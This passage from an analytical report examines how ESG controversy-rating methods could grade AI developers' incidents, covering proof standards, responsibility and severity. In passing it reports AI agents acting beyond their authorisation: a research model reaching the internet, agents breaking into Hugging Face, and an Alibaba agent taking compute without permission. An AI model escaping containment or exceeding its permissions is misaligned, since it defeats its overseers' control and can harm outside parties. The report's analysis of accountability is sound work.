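AI developers that belong to larger groups are another difficulty. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose market value mostly reflects search and advertising, and Alibaba Cloud is part of a retail group. Under the older weights, an incident at either developer would get a weight of one third because of the group's other businesses, which have little to do with frontier AI.

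The newer model also leaves out customer safety and privacy, which the older score includes. Its ten categories cover matters such as bribery, wages, pollution and human rights, so a lawsuit over a user's death might not be counted.

### Dividing by users

The number of users is a more natural denominator for consumer harms. In an invented example, developer A has 800 million users and 8 reported incidents, and developer B has 20 million users and 1 incident. A looks eight times worse by raw count, but B looks five times worse per user, with 5 incidents per 100 million users compared with A's 1.

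This second ranking is better than the first, but B's rate is based on a single case. If one more incident were found, the rate would double to 10. The standard 95 per cent range for rare events runs from about 0.4 to 2 incidents per 100 million users for A, and from about 0.1 to 28 for B. The ranges overlap, so it is unclear which developer is worse. A rater should publish the range with the rate and avoid ranking developers on differences that a single case could reverse.

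Dividing by users also corrects only for A's larger user base, not for the extra press attention that inflates its count. The number of reported incidents depends on how many people use a product, how often it harms them, and what share of the harms the press discovers. Suppose that reporters find 80 per cent of A's incidents but only 20 per cent of B's. Then A had 10 incidents in total and B had 5, or 1.25 per 100 million users for A and 25 for B. B's rate is now twenty times A's, up from five times. In practice nobody knows these shares, but the example shows why a rate per user still favours the company that gets less press attention.

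Accurate user numbers are also hard to get. Companies choose whether to announce weekly or monthly users, and many people use a model through another firm's app. For models that anyone can download and run, which Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba offer, there may be no reliable count.

Even with perfect data, dividing by the number of users makes no sense for containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment its developer meant to keep it in. The model may be unreleased, and the public is no safer from it because the developer also runs a popular chatbot. If a lab with 800 million users and a lab with 20 million each let a research model reach the internet, dividing by users would make the first lab's failure look forty times smaller. The rate for a lab with no products couldn't be calculated.

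Better yardsticks exist in principle, such as the number of agents a lab runs internally or the hours they work, but outsiders rarely know them. Until they do, a rater should count containment failures in full. The same reasoning can be applied to the five incident types in the source protocol:

| Incident type | Divide by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users or bystanders | Users, or hours of use if known | More use creates more occasions for harm |
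| Criminal misuse of a model | Users for everyday fraud, nothing for rare and grave campaigns | Grave misuse depends more on the model's abilities and the developer's monitoring |
| Security breach at the developer | Nothing | Stolen model weights are equally dangerous whatever the number of users |
| Model acting beyond its authorisation | Users for released products, nothing for internal models | Internal models put outsiders at risk without having customers |
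| Broken public commitment | Nothing | A company does not make more promises because it has more users |

### The penalty for self-reporting

Attention bias is a particular problem when developers disclose their own incidents. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had misused its model in an espionage campaign. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training after a research model gained limited internet access. Both announcements attracted wide coverage, and ordinary controversy rules would count each one against the company that made it.

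RepRisk's exclusion of company self-disclosures would not prevent this, because the news reports that follow an announcement are third-party sources. If a global outlet carried the story, the story would count as high reach. A competitor that had the same problem but kept quiet about it, or never noticed it, would have nothing on its record.

The two cases call for different treatment. In Anthropic's case, the hackers had real targets, some of which might eventually have disclosed the attacks themselves. The disclosure shows that Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign at some point, but it does not undo the harm, and a rater still has to decide how far the developer is responsible for what criminals do with its model. OpenAI's case looks more like a near miss. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the access or the pause. Stopping a training run is costly, so the pause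 is better evidence of how the company behaves than a statement of principle would be. The containment failure still belongs on the record, but if a rater penalized OpenAI as heavily as a company caught hiding the same event, other developers would learn not to disclose such events.

### Tagging and crediting disclosure

The source protocol already records who disclosed each incident. The easiest remedy is to also record who discovered it, which can be a different party, as in the Hugging Face case, and to publish both tags. The tags don't change any scores, but they let readers see whether a developer's incidents mostly come to light through its own announcements or through victims, journalists and prosecutors, which is informative even when the totals are biased.

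A stronger remedy is to reduce the penalty for an incident that the developer discloses first. ESG practice offers a partial precedent, since Sustainalytics' impact assessment includes remediation (what a company has done to manage, reverse or compensate for the harm). The Future of Life Institute also asks its reviewers whether a company disclosed an incident openly. Neither organization sets a fixed reduction for companies that come forward.

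The discount for disclosure needs to be larger when an incident is less likely to be discovered. Suppose an incident lowers a developer's score by 4 points whoever reveals it. A developer that stays silent loses those points only if somebody finds out, so silence has the lower expected penalty unless discovery is certain. If disclosure halves the penalty to 2 points, it becomes the better choice when the chance of discovery is above 50 per cent. For an internal failure with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 20 points before disclosure became worthwhile.

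Few scales could accommodate a penalty like that, so reducing the penalty for self-reported incidents will not by itself persuade a calculating company to reveal its best-hidden failures. Giving outside evaluators access to internal logs makes discovery more likely, which encourages disclosure more than any plausible change in points. The rater can also waive the penalty for a first near miss that the developer reports promptly and in detail, while keeping the case on the public record and applying the full penalty for a repeat. A waiver is harder to justify when people have been hurt. In those cases, the reduction should apply only to the part of the grade that reflects how the company handled the incident, because the victims' losses are the same whoever disclosed them.

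The obvious objection is that companies will game the credit for disclosing incidents. A developer could publish many trivial incidents to look candid, or announce an incident the night before a newspaper publishes its investigation. It could also choose incidents that make its model look good, such as one in which skilled hackers chose to use it.

A rater can deal with most of this by tying the credit to the incident rather than the company. A disclosure can then reduce the penalty only for the incident it describes, at most to zero, so a company gains nothing by filing many trivial reports. The rater should also require that the disclosure come before any outside report or press inquiry, within a fixed time after the company learned of the problem, and with enough detail for others to check. If important facts turn out to be missing, the rater should withdraw the credit.

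Under these rules, OpenAI would have earned no credit for admitting in July that the agents were its own, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack. Its August technical report would have a better claim to credit because it revealed the missed warning signs, although OpenAI's silence since May, when it first noticed irregular activity, would count against it. Companies could still choose to disclose only the incidents that flatter them. A rater can accept this, because the public still learns about a real incident and the company gains at most a smaller penalty.

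### When the record is empty

Giving credit for disclosure does not help in grading a developer with no recorded incidents. ESG rating providers describe companies with no recorded controversies in very different ways. In LSEG's example, the 20 utilities with no controversies each got 100 per cent and an A+. RepRisk leaves its violator flag blank and defines a blank as "no strong evidence" of a violation. Morningstar Sustainalytics uses the label "No evidence of relevant controversies".

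The last two are less misleading than an A+, but neither distinguishes a widely watched company from one that hardly anyone has watched. An AI conduct score should use "no incidents found" when the rater has searched properly and found nothing, and "not enough evidence" when the search could not have found much.

The rater needs a test for choosing between them that does not depend on the incidents themselves. A workable test would have three conditions: the team searched in the language of the developer's home market, the press there writes regularly about the company on any subject, and at least one channel, such as an outside evaluator or full answers to the quarterly questions, gave the team a view of internal failures. If any condition is not met, the developer gets "not enough evidence".

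If a developer has some recorded incidents, comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by checking how many animals from a first catch turn up in a second. Suppose one database lists 20 incidents for a developer, another lists 30, and 15 appear in both. The estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 15, or 40, of which the two databases together list 35. For a developer that gets less attention, with 4 and 5 incidents listed and only 1 in common, the estimated total is 20, of which they list 8. The second estimate is very unreliable because the numbers are so small. The method also assumes that the sources are independent, but AI incident databases draw on much of the same press coverage. They therefore overlap more than independent sources would, which makes the estimate too low. Still, finding only 8 of an estimated 20 or more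 incidents is a good reason to withhold a favourable grade.

A secretive developer might well prefer "not enough evidence" to a D. To discourage developers from withholding information to get this label, the rater should never convert it into an average or neutral score, and should print the questions the developer declined to answer next to it.

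## Deciding whether a report is reliable and the company responsible

A trustworthy newspaper can accurately report a lawsuit whose claims turn out to be false. So besides checking the source, a rater has to judge whether the alleged event happened, and whether the company was responsible for it or merely did business with whoever was.

### Standards of proof

An outside firm vets most of MSCI's sources and MSCI's staff vet the rest, but nobody checks the allegations themselves or judges their merit. An accusation counts even if no court or regulator has taken it up. This suits a product that warns investors about reputational risk, because false accusations damage reputations too. Using the same method to score conduct would mean grading AI developers on unverified accusations.

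Morningstar Sustainalytics requires at least two reliable sources for any assessment, one of them from the past three years. For a downgrade to Category 4 or 5, the two worst ratings, both sources must be from the past three years, and at least one must be a major news outlet, a leading international NGO, a court, a regulatory filing or the company's own reporting. Analysts judge each source on its accuracy, its use of evidence and its political bias.

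The rule's weakness is that it counts publishers instead of witnesses. Two newspapers that quote the same anonymous official would satisfy it, even though neither has another source. An engineer's signed account of a containment failure would fail it if only a trade newsletter published the account.

ISS STOXX labels cases according to whether somebody has complained, an authority is investigating, or an authority has verified the claim. To verify a claim, an authority must confirm that the conduct breaches an international norm and that the company is responsible. The authority must have first-hand knowledge or draw on other authoritative sources, and cannot just repeat an accusation. The company itself counts as an authority, so an admission is enough. A red signal requires verification, and a credible but unverified allegation gets at most an amber one, however severe the harm.

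The data firm Clarity AI is stricter still. Its *Global Norms Screening Methodology* (2026) requires confirmed findings of wrongdoing, or findings under appeal, for a "Violation", and the allegation must come from an official body, a government source or an NGO. A company still under investigation goes on a watchlist instead. The company also has four months from the first allegation to look into the matter before the label can become "Violation".

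This would protect AI developers from rumours but leave most of their incidents unconfirmed. Clarity AI accepts findings from both official and unofficial investigations, but few outsiders investigate failures inside AI labs. A standard for AI should emphasise first-hand knowledge, as ISS does, without adopting Clarity AI's requirement that an investigation has already reached findings.

### Checks on the analysts

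ISS must put the allegation to the company in every amber or red case, and it sends the company a draft report before publication. Other analysts review the draft, and a committee must approve any move into or out of the two worst scores. When Sustainalytics is considering a Category 4 or 5 rating, it emails the company to invite corrections of fact, and a committee reviews the result. At Clarity AI, a language model finds candidate cases and specialists investigate them. A separate team can overrule the specialists, and two senior managers must then agree.

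Sustainalytics accepts only public documents as evidence, while ISS will also consider unpublished material, such as an outside review of a company's procedures, as long as it would not move the share price. AI developers will often want to answer an allegation with internal logs. If the rater relies on confidential logs, readers cannot check the grade, but banning confidential evidence could keep a developer from disproving a false allegation. An outside evaluator could solve this by examining the logs and publicly confirming what they show.

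Companies have much better access to the process than their accusers. ISS consults NGOs and other stakeholders while it gathers facts but does not show them its drafts, so a company can argue for softer wording without the injured people or their representatives seeing the argument. Appeals are also limited, because they go to the same firm that issued the grade. ISS keeps talking to the company for as long as the assessment stands, and Sustainalytics takes comments through an online portal.

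### What EU law adds

ESG rating providers operating in the European Union have needed authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, since 2 July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) aims to make ratings more transparent and protect their integrity. It sets criteria for providers and requires them to disclose information about their work, according to Mondaq's *New EU Regulation on ESG Ratings*.

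Controversy scores appear to fall under the legal definition of an ESG rating. The ESG vendor Speeki summarises that definition as an opinion or score about an organisation's ESG profile, exposure to ESG risks or impact on ESG factors, based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system. ESMA's *Defined ranking system* (2026) explains that such a system expresses a value judgement through two or more ordered categories, including a highest and a lowest. MSCI's scores and Sustainalytics' five categories fit that description. Clarity AI approved its methodology two days before the rules took effect, and it calls its three outcomes ratings. A bare list of incidents would probably fall outside the definition because it does not rank companies.

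These duties mainly concern disclosure and supervision, so a provider could probably meet them using either MSCI's or ISS's standard of proof. Whether an AI conduct score would need authorisation depends partly on who issues it. ESMA's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) asks whether an organisation publishes or distributes ratings as a professional or commercial service. A firm that sold the score to European investors would probably have to answer yes, while a non-profit that gave it away would have a better case for exemption.

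### The dispute over bias at Sustainalytics

The best-documented challenge to controversy research began with JLens, a network of Jewish investors. In 2016 and 2020, JLens questioned whether Sustainalytics' human rights research was biased against Israel and broke US laws against boycotting the country. An Illinois state board and New York's comptroller then asked Morningstar, which owns Sustainalytics, to respond. Morningstar hired the law firm White & Case, which interviewed more than 40 people and reviewed around 140,000 documents, according to *A Letter from Joe Mansueto and Kunal Kapoor*, written by the company's chairman and chief executive.

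The firm's findings appear in *Report of Independent Investigative Counsel Regarding Alleged Anti-Israel Bias in Morningstar, Inc* (Lee, 2022). Lee found no "pervasive nor systemic bias" and no product that recommended divestment, but did find biased results in one small product, the Human Rights Radar. Of the 145 companies analysed there, 42 were listed mainly for involvement in the Palestinian territories, far more than for any other region. Yet 40 per cent of the companies listed over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict had no human rights controversy rating.

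The evidence on the main controversy product was more mixed. Sixty companies had a human rights rating of Category 3 or worse, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict contributed to 21 of those ratings. None of the 21 was in Category 5, although 13 per cent of the sixty were. Lee suggested that heavy media coverage could explain the conflict's large share without any bias. The analysts may therefore not have been prejudiced, but the ratings would still have an attention bias towards conflicts that receive more coverage.

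*How to Curb Anti-Israel Bias Inside ESG Risk Ratings* (2022), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used the same evidence to argue that the bias was systemic. Its best argument concerned the internal guidance for the team that screened incidents. The guidance stated that in occupied territories with systematic abuses, "any business activity in that region is connected to the violations". This assumes a connection before anyone has looked at what the company did. In Sustainalytics' defence, the same guidance separated minor sales from direct violations, and minor sales usually led to only a Category 1 rating.

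FDD's demand that Sustainalytics stop using Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the United Nations as sources is harder to accept. Employees told Lee that banning every source with a viewpoint would leave few sources or none. They also valued Who Profits, a group that opposes the occupation, because it was one of the few with people on the ground. Lee recommended removing sources that spread falsehoods, disclosing the rest and training analysts to allow for their views. This is sound advice for grading AI developers too, because the people who look hardest for safety failures often campaign on the subject.

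After the report, eighteen state treasurers wrote to Morningstar to object to its products, and in October 2022 the company promised further changes and an outside review by two experts. Accounts differ on who chose the experts. JNS's *Report unnecessary for Morningstar to refer to occupied territory to assess companies* reported that the coalition of complainants chose one, but according to the coalition's own statement, Morningstar chose both.

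Newton and Wolff (2024), in *Independent Experts Initial Report*, warned Sustainalytics against treating a credible source as proof of a credible allegation. Activists could stage a protest, the press would cover it, and analysts could then count the coverage as a reputational risk. Newton and Wolff called this a "squawkers veto". They wanted analysts to corroborate the alleged activity itself, name the human right affected, and apply a test from international criminal law by showing that the company's conduct had a substantial effect on the violation. Corroboration is a reasonable demand of any rater, but the criminal-law test is less suitable because investors buy this research partly to learn of problems before a court has ruled.

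Their main recommendation was to abolish the incident type "Occupied Territories/Disputed Regions", the only one defined by geography. They argued that the general human rights category would still cover real violations and that companies in disputed areas should face the same standards as companies elsewhere. Sustainalytics abolished the type in April 2024.

In December it went further, with a new Morningstar Sustainalytics methodology that made human rights issues connected to "contiguous territorial disputes" (disputes over land that borders the rival parties) ineligible for research. The examples include the Israeli-Palestinian conflict area, Kashmir, Western Sahara, Nagorno-Karabakh and parts of eastern Ukraine. Sustainalytics argued that partisan reporting, conflicting norms and a lack of verifiable data made objective research impossible in such areas.

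*Independent Experts Supplemental Report* (Newton and Wolff, 2024) approved the changes. It found no biased ratings, and no company cited for a human rights controversy connected to the Israeli-Palestinian area. But Sustainalytics had already stopped covering such controversies, so there should have been none to find. In BJF's *Statement on Final Morningstar Anti-Israel Bias Report*, the coalition welcomed the result and claimed that Morningstar had earlier removed unfair ratings from over 100 firms, a fall of 94 per cent.

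Phil Bloomer, who heads the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, called the exclusion "mystifying" and argued that investors need more information about such conflicts (*Investing firm to stop assessing human rights risk in 'contiguous territorial disputes'*, from JTA). Responsible Investor's *Sustainalytics to stop covering human rights issues in 'contiguous territorial disputes'* reported concern among investors as well.

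Companies should not lose marks merely for operating in a disputed place. Reliable evidence from such places is scarce, but a rater can deal with that case by case, by withholding a score until somebody corroborates the claim. Excluding the whole subject throws out the well-documented cases too. An AI rater that excluded military use because the reporting is partisan would make the same mistake.

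### Who counts as responsible

MSCI defines a company's role by how much control it had over avoiding or reducing the harm. The role is direct if the company's own operations, products or staff allegedly caused or contributed to the harm. It is indirect if the company is linked to the harm through a business partner or government customer, or if a third party misused the product. MSCI also treats the role as indirect while it is uncertain and under investigation. The difference between direct and indirect changes a case's score by only one point.

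| Situation | MSCI | Morningstar Sustainalytics | ISS STOXX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-owner of the company at fault | Direct from 30% | Controlling above 50%, minority at 10–50%, insignificant typically below 20% | Takes on the case at 50%, or with a controlling stake |
| Partner in a joint venture | Direct from 30%, or as main operator | Every partner counts as controlling | Every partner takes on the case |
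| Supplier of a product | Direct if the product contributed to harm, indirect if others misused it | Analysts judge accountability | Contributes to the harm |
| Customer of the company at fault | Indirect | Analysts record a supply-chain incident | Linked, but contributes if it fails to use its influence in time |

If a cloud company owned 40 per cent of an AI developer without controlling it, MSCI would treat the cloud company as directly involved in the developer's incidents. Sustainalytics would usually reduce its accountability because it is a minority owner, and ISS would not attribute the incidents to it on the basis of ownership. If the stake were 29 per cent, MSCI would no longer treat the company as directly involved. Sustainalytics leaves more room for judgement, since its lower two bands overlap and its analysts can find control without a majority stake. For AI developers, the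 power to delay a release or change a safeguard is better evidence of responsibility than the percentage of shares owned.

### Google and the Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Two former Google engineers founded it, and in August 2024 Google hired them back and paid for a licence to the start-up's technology. Families sued both companies over deaths and other harm to children. In the best-known case, a 14-year-old boy in Florida had died by suicide six months before the licence deal. Google denied any part in designing or running the chatbots. A judge let the claims against it proceed in 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

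Google bought a licence, not the company, so MSCI's ownership test points to an indirect role. But the families alleged that Google had contributed to the product, and MSCI counts an alleged contribution as direct. Because MSCI does not judge the merit of allegations, the wording of a complaint could determine how it classifies Google's role. ISS would treat Google as a contributor if it had supplied technology or computing to Character.AI. If Google was only a customer, ISS would initially treat it only as linked.

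The dates matter more than these labels, because a deal in August cannot make Google responsible for a death in February. The case against Google depends on what it supplied or knew before the death, and the public record on that contains allegations and a denial. A rater should list the case, mark Google's responsibility as unproven, and leave the case out of the score unless first-hand evidence emerges. For deaths after the deal, the rater should also check whether Google had gained any say over the product's safety.

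Graders must also decide which part of Google to grade. The Future of Life Institute's index grades Google DeepMind, while the lawsuits named Google. ISS passes cases from a subsidiary up to its parent but never down. Sustainalytics would attach a parent's case to a subsidiary that was involved, made the conduct possible or benefited from it. Google DeepMind arguably benefited, since one of the returning founders joined its work on the Gemini models. But gaining an employee is weak evidence of how safely a lab behaves, so the case belongs on the parent's record unless DeepMind itself helped build or oversee the chatbots.

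### Anthropic and the Minab school strike

In February 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a strike hit a school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed many children. The US military gets access to Anthropic's model Claude partly through Palantir, whose software helps officers analyse intelligence and choose targets. Press reports linked Claude to the strike through that software, but Claude's use in the strike remains unconfirmed.

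The rater must first establish whether anyone used Claude in planning this strike and, if so, whether its output affected the choice of target. Evidence that the military used Claude elsewhere in the campaign would not establish either. Several newspapers could satisfy Sustainalytics' two-source rule even if they all relied on the same few officials. ISS would want an authority with first-hand knowledge, such as a military inquiry, Palantir or Anthropic itself. Clarity AI would also need confirmed findings before it recorded a violation.

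If Claude did play a part, Anthropic's role would probably count as indirect under MSCI's rules, because its link would run through a partner and a government customer. Third-party misuse fits less well, because a military that selects targets with a targeting system is using it as intended. ISS would probably class Anthropic as a supplier that contributed. Neither MSCI's label nor ISS's distinguishes a developer that knowingly allowed its model to help select targets from one whose partner broke the contract.

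A rater of AI developers should ask what uses the contract allowed, whether Anthropic could see how the military used its model, whether it had tested the model for such work, and what it did after the reports appeared. The rater should keep the case on record without a score until someone confirms that the model was involved. MSCI calls a company's role indirect when that role is uncertain. Doing so here would be unfair, because it would count against Anthropic before anyone had shown that its model was involved.

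### Open models that others modify

If a criminal downloaded an open model from Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba, removed its safeguards with extra training and used it to commit fraud, MSCI would probably call this misuse by a third party and classify the developer's role as indirect. If the unmodified model gave a user dangerous medical advice, the developer's role would be direct, as in MSCI's example of a faulty pacemaker.

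If a rater judges responsibility only by control at the moment of harm, a developer that has released its model will always look less responsible than one that runs its model on its own servers, because it has given up the ability to watch for fraud and block the user. The rater should instead look at the developer's last real decision, which for an open model is usually the release, and ask whether the developer tested how easily others could remove the safeguards and whether it knew the model could give serious help with the crime in question.

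Mistral's objection that users of open models add their own safety controls deserves some weight. A hospital that builds a medical service on an open model takes over part of the responsibility for testing it. Someone who trains a dangerous new ability into a model also takes over part of the responsibility. But if the model already had the ability and the modification only removed a refusal, the original developer still contributed to the risk. The rater also needs proof of which model the criminal used, since copies circulate under new names.

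### A rule of evidence for AI incidents

A rater of AI developers could publish the following rule, under which it judges the proof for a claim and the developer's role separately. It would label each claim individually, since a single case may contain several.

| Proof | What it takes | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | The developer admits the fact, or a court, regulator or investigator with first-hand access finds it | Counts | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
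| Corroborated | Two sources with separate first-hand knowledge agree | Counts, and the rater revisits it when new evidence appears | Two engineers independently describe the same failed safeguard |
| Alleged | A reliable source reports a specific claim | None, but the case is public | Claude's part in the Minab strike |
| Disproved | First-hand evidence contradicts the claim | None, and the correction is public | Logs checked by an outside evaluator show that another company's model was responsible |

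1. **Count witnesses.** Ten articles based on one person's account count as one source. A source's political views do not disqualify it, but the rater must disclose them.
2. **Assign a role only when the evidence allows.** The role is direct if the developer's own decision or unmodified product caused the harm. It is contributory if others caused the harm and the developer skipped a reasonable safeguard within its power. A developer that had only a business connection is linked, which does not lower its score. If the facts are missing, leave the role blank.
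3. **Let both sides reply.** Send the draft to the developer and to the people who made the complaint, removing details that could identify a confidential source. Give them ten working days and publish their answers.
4. **Limit secret evidence.** Confidential documents can change a decision only if an independent evaluator has seen them and publicly confirms what they show.
5. **Record refusals.** If only the developer can settle a claim and it will not answer, the claim stays "alleged", but the refusal appears beside the grade.
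6. **Exclude claims, never subjects.** Weak evidence can keep a claim out of the score, but no topic is off limits because it is political.
7. **Hear appeals separately.** Developers and complainants can both appeal to someone who did not work on the case. That person gives written reasons, and a public log shows every change to the grade.

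## Grading how severe an incident is

After deciding which claims to count, a rater has to grade how severe each incident is. An AI developer's record may include a user's death, millions of abusive images and the escape of an AI agent that hurt nobody. ESG providers rank incidents mainly by the harm they caused, so their scales work much better for the death and the images than for the escape.

### MSCI's severity tables

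MSCI publishes the most detailed scale. Its analysts first choose one of four levels for the nature of the harm, depending on how far anyone can undo it. When the victims are people, the levels are:

- very serious: death, permanent disability, torture, rape or enslavement
- serious: debilitating injury or illness
- medium: minor injury or illness that doctors can treat
- minimal: harm that people only expect or that nobody has yet defined, and procedural failings with little or no damage

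They then choose one of four levels for scale, usually by the number of people affected. Data breaches have much higher thresholds, presumably because one breach can expose millions of records. The table gives both sets of thresholds and the severity for each combination.

| Scale | People affected | People affected by a data breach | Very serious harm | Serious harm | Medium harm | Minimal harm |
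|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely widespread | 1,000 or more | 1 million or more | Very severe | Severe | Severe | Moderate |
| Extensive | 25–999 | 50,000–999,999 | Very severe | Severe | Moderate | Moderate |
| Limited | 10–24 | 3,000–49,999 | Severe | Moderate | Minor | Minor |
| Low | Under 10 | Under 3,000 | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Minor |

MSCI calls these criteria indicative. Analysts can also go by the number of countries involved, the area of land damaged or the size of a fine.

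Exacerbating circumstances raise the severity by one level. They apply if the case harmed an especially vulnerable group or ecosystem, or if the company allegedly obstructed an investigation, covered up the event or punished workers who spoke out. An AI developer that fired a whistleblower could get a worse grade for the incident the whistleblower had reported. The groups MSCI considers vulnerable are indigenous peoples, groups identified in United Nations human rights reports, and civilians from countries in international armed conflicts. The list does not include women or children as such. The victims of the Minab school strike would still qualify because they were Iranian civilians.

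Extenuating circumstances lower the severity by one level, but only for events or practices that ended at least 20 years ago, and no frontier AI developer has a record that old.

The severity, the company's role and the status of the case together determine the score:

| Role and status | Minor case | Moderate case | Severe case | Very severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct role, ongoing | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
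| Direct role, partly concluded | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Direct role, concluded | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Indirect role, ongoing | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect role, partly concluded | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Indirect role, concluded | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A score of 0 gets a red flag, 1 an orange flag, 2 to 4 a yellow flag, and 5 to 10 a green flag.

For an ongoing case in which the company has a direct role, MSCI's score drops three points from moderate to severe but only one from severe to very severe. If a chatbot contributed to nine deaths and MSCI treated them as one such case, it would be moderate and score 4, but a tenth death would make it severe and lower the score to 1.

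How analysts group incidents matters just as much. MSCI can combine many lawsuits about one practice into a single case. Ten wrongful-death suits against a developer would score 1 as a group. As separate cases, each would score 4, and so would the company, because its worst case sets its overall score. MSCI used to lower scores for patterns of incidents but dropped that rule in October 2025, which makes the grouping more important. A rater of AI developers should group incidents by the weakness behind them, so that harm to ten users from the same faulty safeguard counts as one case.

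### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's Grok undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of these showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

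The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Still, the newspaper and the non-profit analysed the images separately and both found abuse on a very large scale, so the case can be counted as corroborated.

MSCI's own analysts might grade the case differently. What follows is one reading of their published tables, and each step involves a judgement.

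The rater first judges the kind of harm. MSCI classes sexual abuse of minors as very serious, other sexual violence as serious and sexual harassment as medium, but its table does not mention generated images. "Very serious" seems right for sexualised images of real children, because the children cannot take the images back once they circulate. A rater who considered only the images of adults and classed them as harassment would rate the harm as medium, but with more than 1,000 victims the case would still be severe.

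The scale is harder to judge because MSCI counts people and the estimates count images. One child may appear in many images, and some of the children may be invented. If all the children were real, each would have to appear in more than 23 of the 23,000 images on average for there to be fewer than 1,000 children. The exact number hardly matters, though, because very serious harm to 25 people already counts as very severe.

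The choice of theme could matter more. The human rights theme and the ordinary thresholds fit because most of the people in the images were not acting as customers. Under the data-breach thresholds, 23,000 children would count as "limited" and the case would be severe. However, MSCI can open several cases on the same events under different themes, and the worst one would set the company's score.

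xAI's role is better read as direct than indirect, because users only typed requests and xAI's own system produced the images. A direct role gives the ongoing case a score of 0 and a red flag. X put the responsibility on users when it announced in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. An analyst who agreed with X would treat the images as misuse by third parties and the company's role as indirect, which gives a score of 1 and an orange flag. The difference matters because a company fails MSCI's screens for international norms only if it has a red flag. An orange flag puts it on a watch list.

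Both scores treat the case as ongoing. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the European Commission's investigation was still open in December 2026. But X restricted the feature on 14 January, and an analyst who accepted that as a partial remedy would add one point to either score.

### The Alibaba agent

Alibaba's research agent used company computing power without permission, but nobody outside Alibaba is known to have suffered. The natural judgements are therefore "minimal" harm and "low" scale, which make the case minor. Alibaba's role is direct because the agent was its own, so the ongoing case scores 6, a green flag. MSCI might not open a case at all, because it requires an alleged harm or misconduct. Alibaba would then score 10, also green, if it had no other cases.

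A green flag is a fair rating of how much harm the agent did. It is less helpful for judging how well Alibaba controls its agents, since a system acted beyond its authorisation and a firewall had to catch it.

### Potential harm and very large harm

Under MSCI's tables, harm that is only potential can almost never be graded worse than moderate, however many people are at risk. Even a moderate grade requires an expected impact on at least 25 people. If reports do not specify the extent, analysts assume a limited scale at most and grade the case as minor. Nobody can count the people an escaped AI agent might have harmed, so most near misses at AI labs would be graded minor.

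A cover-up or another exacerbating circumstance can raise the severity by one level. Suppose a developer released a model that it knew could help terrorists build a weapon capable of killing a million people, but nobody had yet used the model that way. The case would rate as moderate, the same as treatable food poisoning among 30 employees. If the developer had also hidden its test results from investigators, the case would rate as severe, but it could not rate as very severe until people came to harm.

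MSCI makes a partial exception for products. It counts a product that poses significant health risks as serious harm, apparently even before anyone has identified a victim. This exception might cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but applying it to an unreleased model would be a stretch.

The Hugging Face breach would also score well under these rules. A data breach that an authority is investigating counts as medium harm. The case would be minor and score 6, the same as Alibaba's, unless the breach turned out to have affected at least 50,000 people or involved a national authority.

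At the other end of the scale, MSCI would give its worst grade, very severe, to a case with 25 deaths and to one with 25 million. This matters little to an investor comparing retailers or banks, which rarely kill thousands of people, but it matters a lot for frontier AI, where many of the risks that worry safety researchers involve thousands or millions of deaths. Even the state laws on frontier AI set their threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, about twice the number MSCI needs for its worst grade. Also, once a developer's score reaches 0, further harm cannot lower it.

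### Cause, cost and danger

RepRisk's analysts rate an incident's severity as low, medium or high based on its consequences (for example, none, injury or death), how many people it affected, and whether it arose from an accident, negligence, intent or a systematic practice. RepRisk's overview does not explain how analysts combine these factors.

The question about cause is a valuable addition because it concerns the company's conduct before the harm. MSCI's exacerbating circumstances cover obstruction and retaliation, but not a decision to operate without safeguards. In the Grok case, Vergnolle cites reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the last quarter. X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports to EU regulators, and in one of them it called the spread of child sexual abuse material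 a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

Some of this is still only alleged. If a court or regulator confirmed it, RepRisk's analysts could attribute the incident to negligence or intent, but MSCI's severity grade would stay the same. The drawback of RepRisk's approach is that its three-level grade doesn't show the cause separately, so an investor who sees "high severity" cannot tell whether many people died or a few people suffered from something the company did on purpose.

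Until September 2025, Morningstar Sustainalytics combined harm, business risk and management quality in one grade. Its analysts judged an incident's severity by its depth, breadth and duration, and also considered whether it was exceptional for the industry. They then gave the event a category from 1 to 5. Category 5 required either a severe impact or serious business risk, and typically involved egregious behaviour, frequent recurrence and little willingness to improve.

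Applying the test for exceptional behaviour to AI incidents would be a mistake. If agents at every lab broke out of their test environments, no single breakout would be exceptional, so each would look less severe.

Morningstar Sustainalytics has defined its five categories more simply since it separated impact from financial risk. Category 1 events have a low impact and Category 2 events a moderate one, and neither carries material financial risk. An event falls in Category 3 if either its impact or its financial risk is significant, Category 4 if either is high, and Category 5 if either is at the most severe level. Sustainalytics uses "scale" for the gravity of the harm and "scope" for its spread, while MSCI uses "scale" for the spread.

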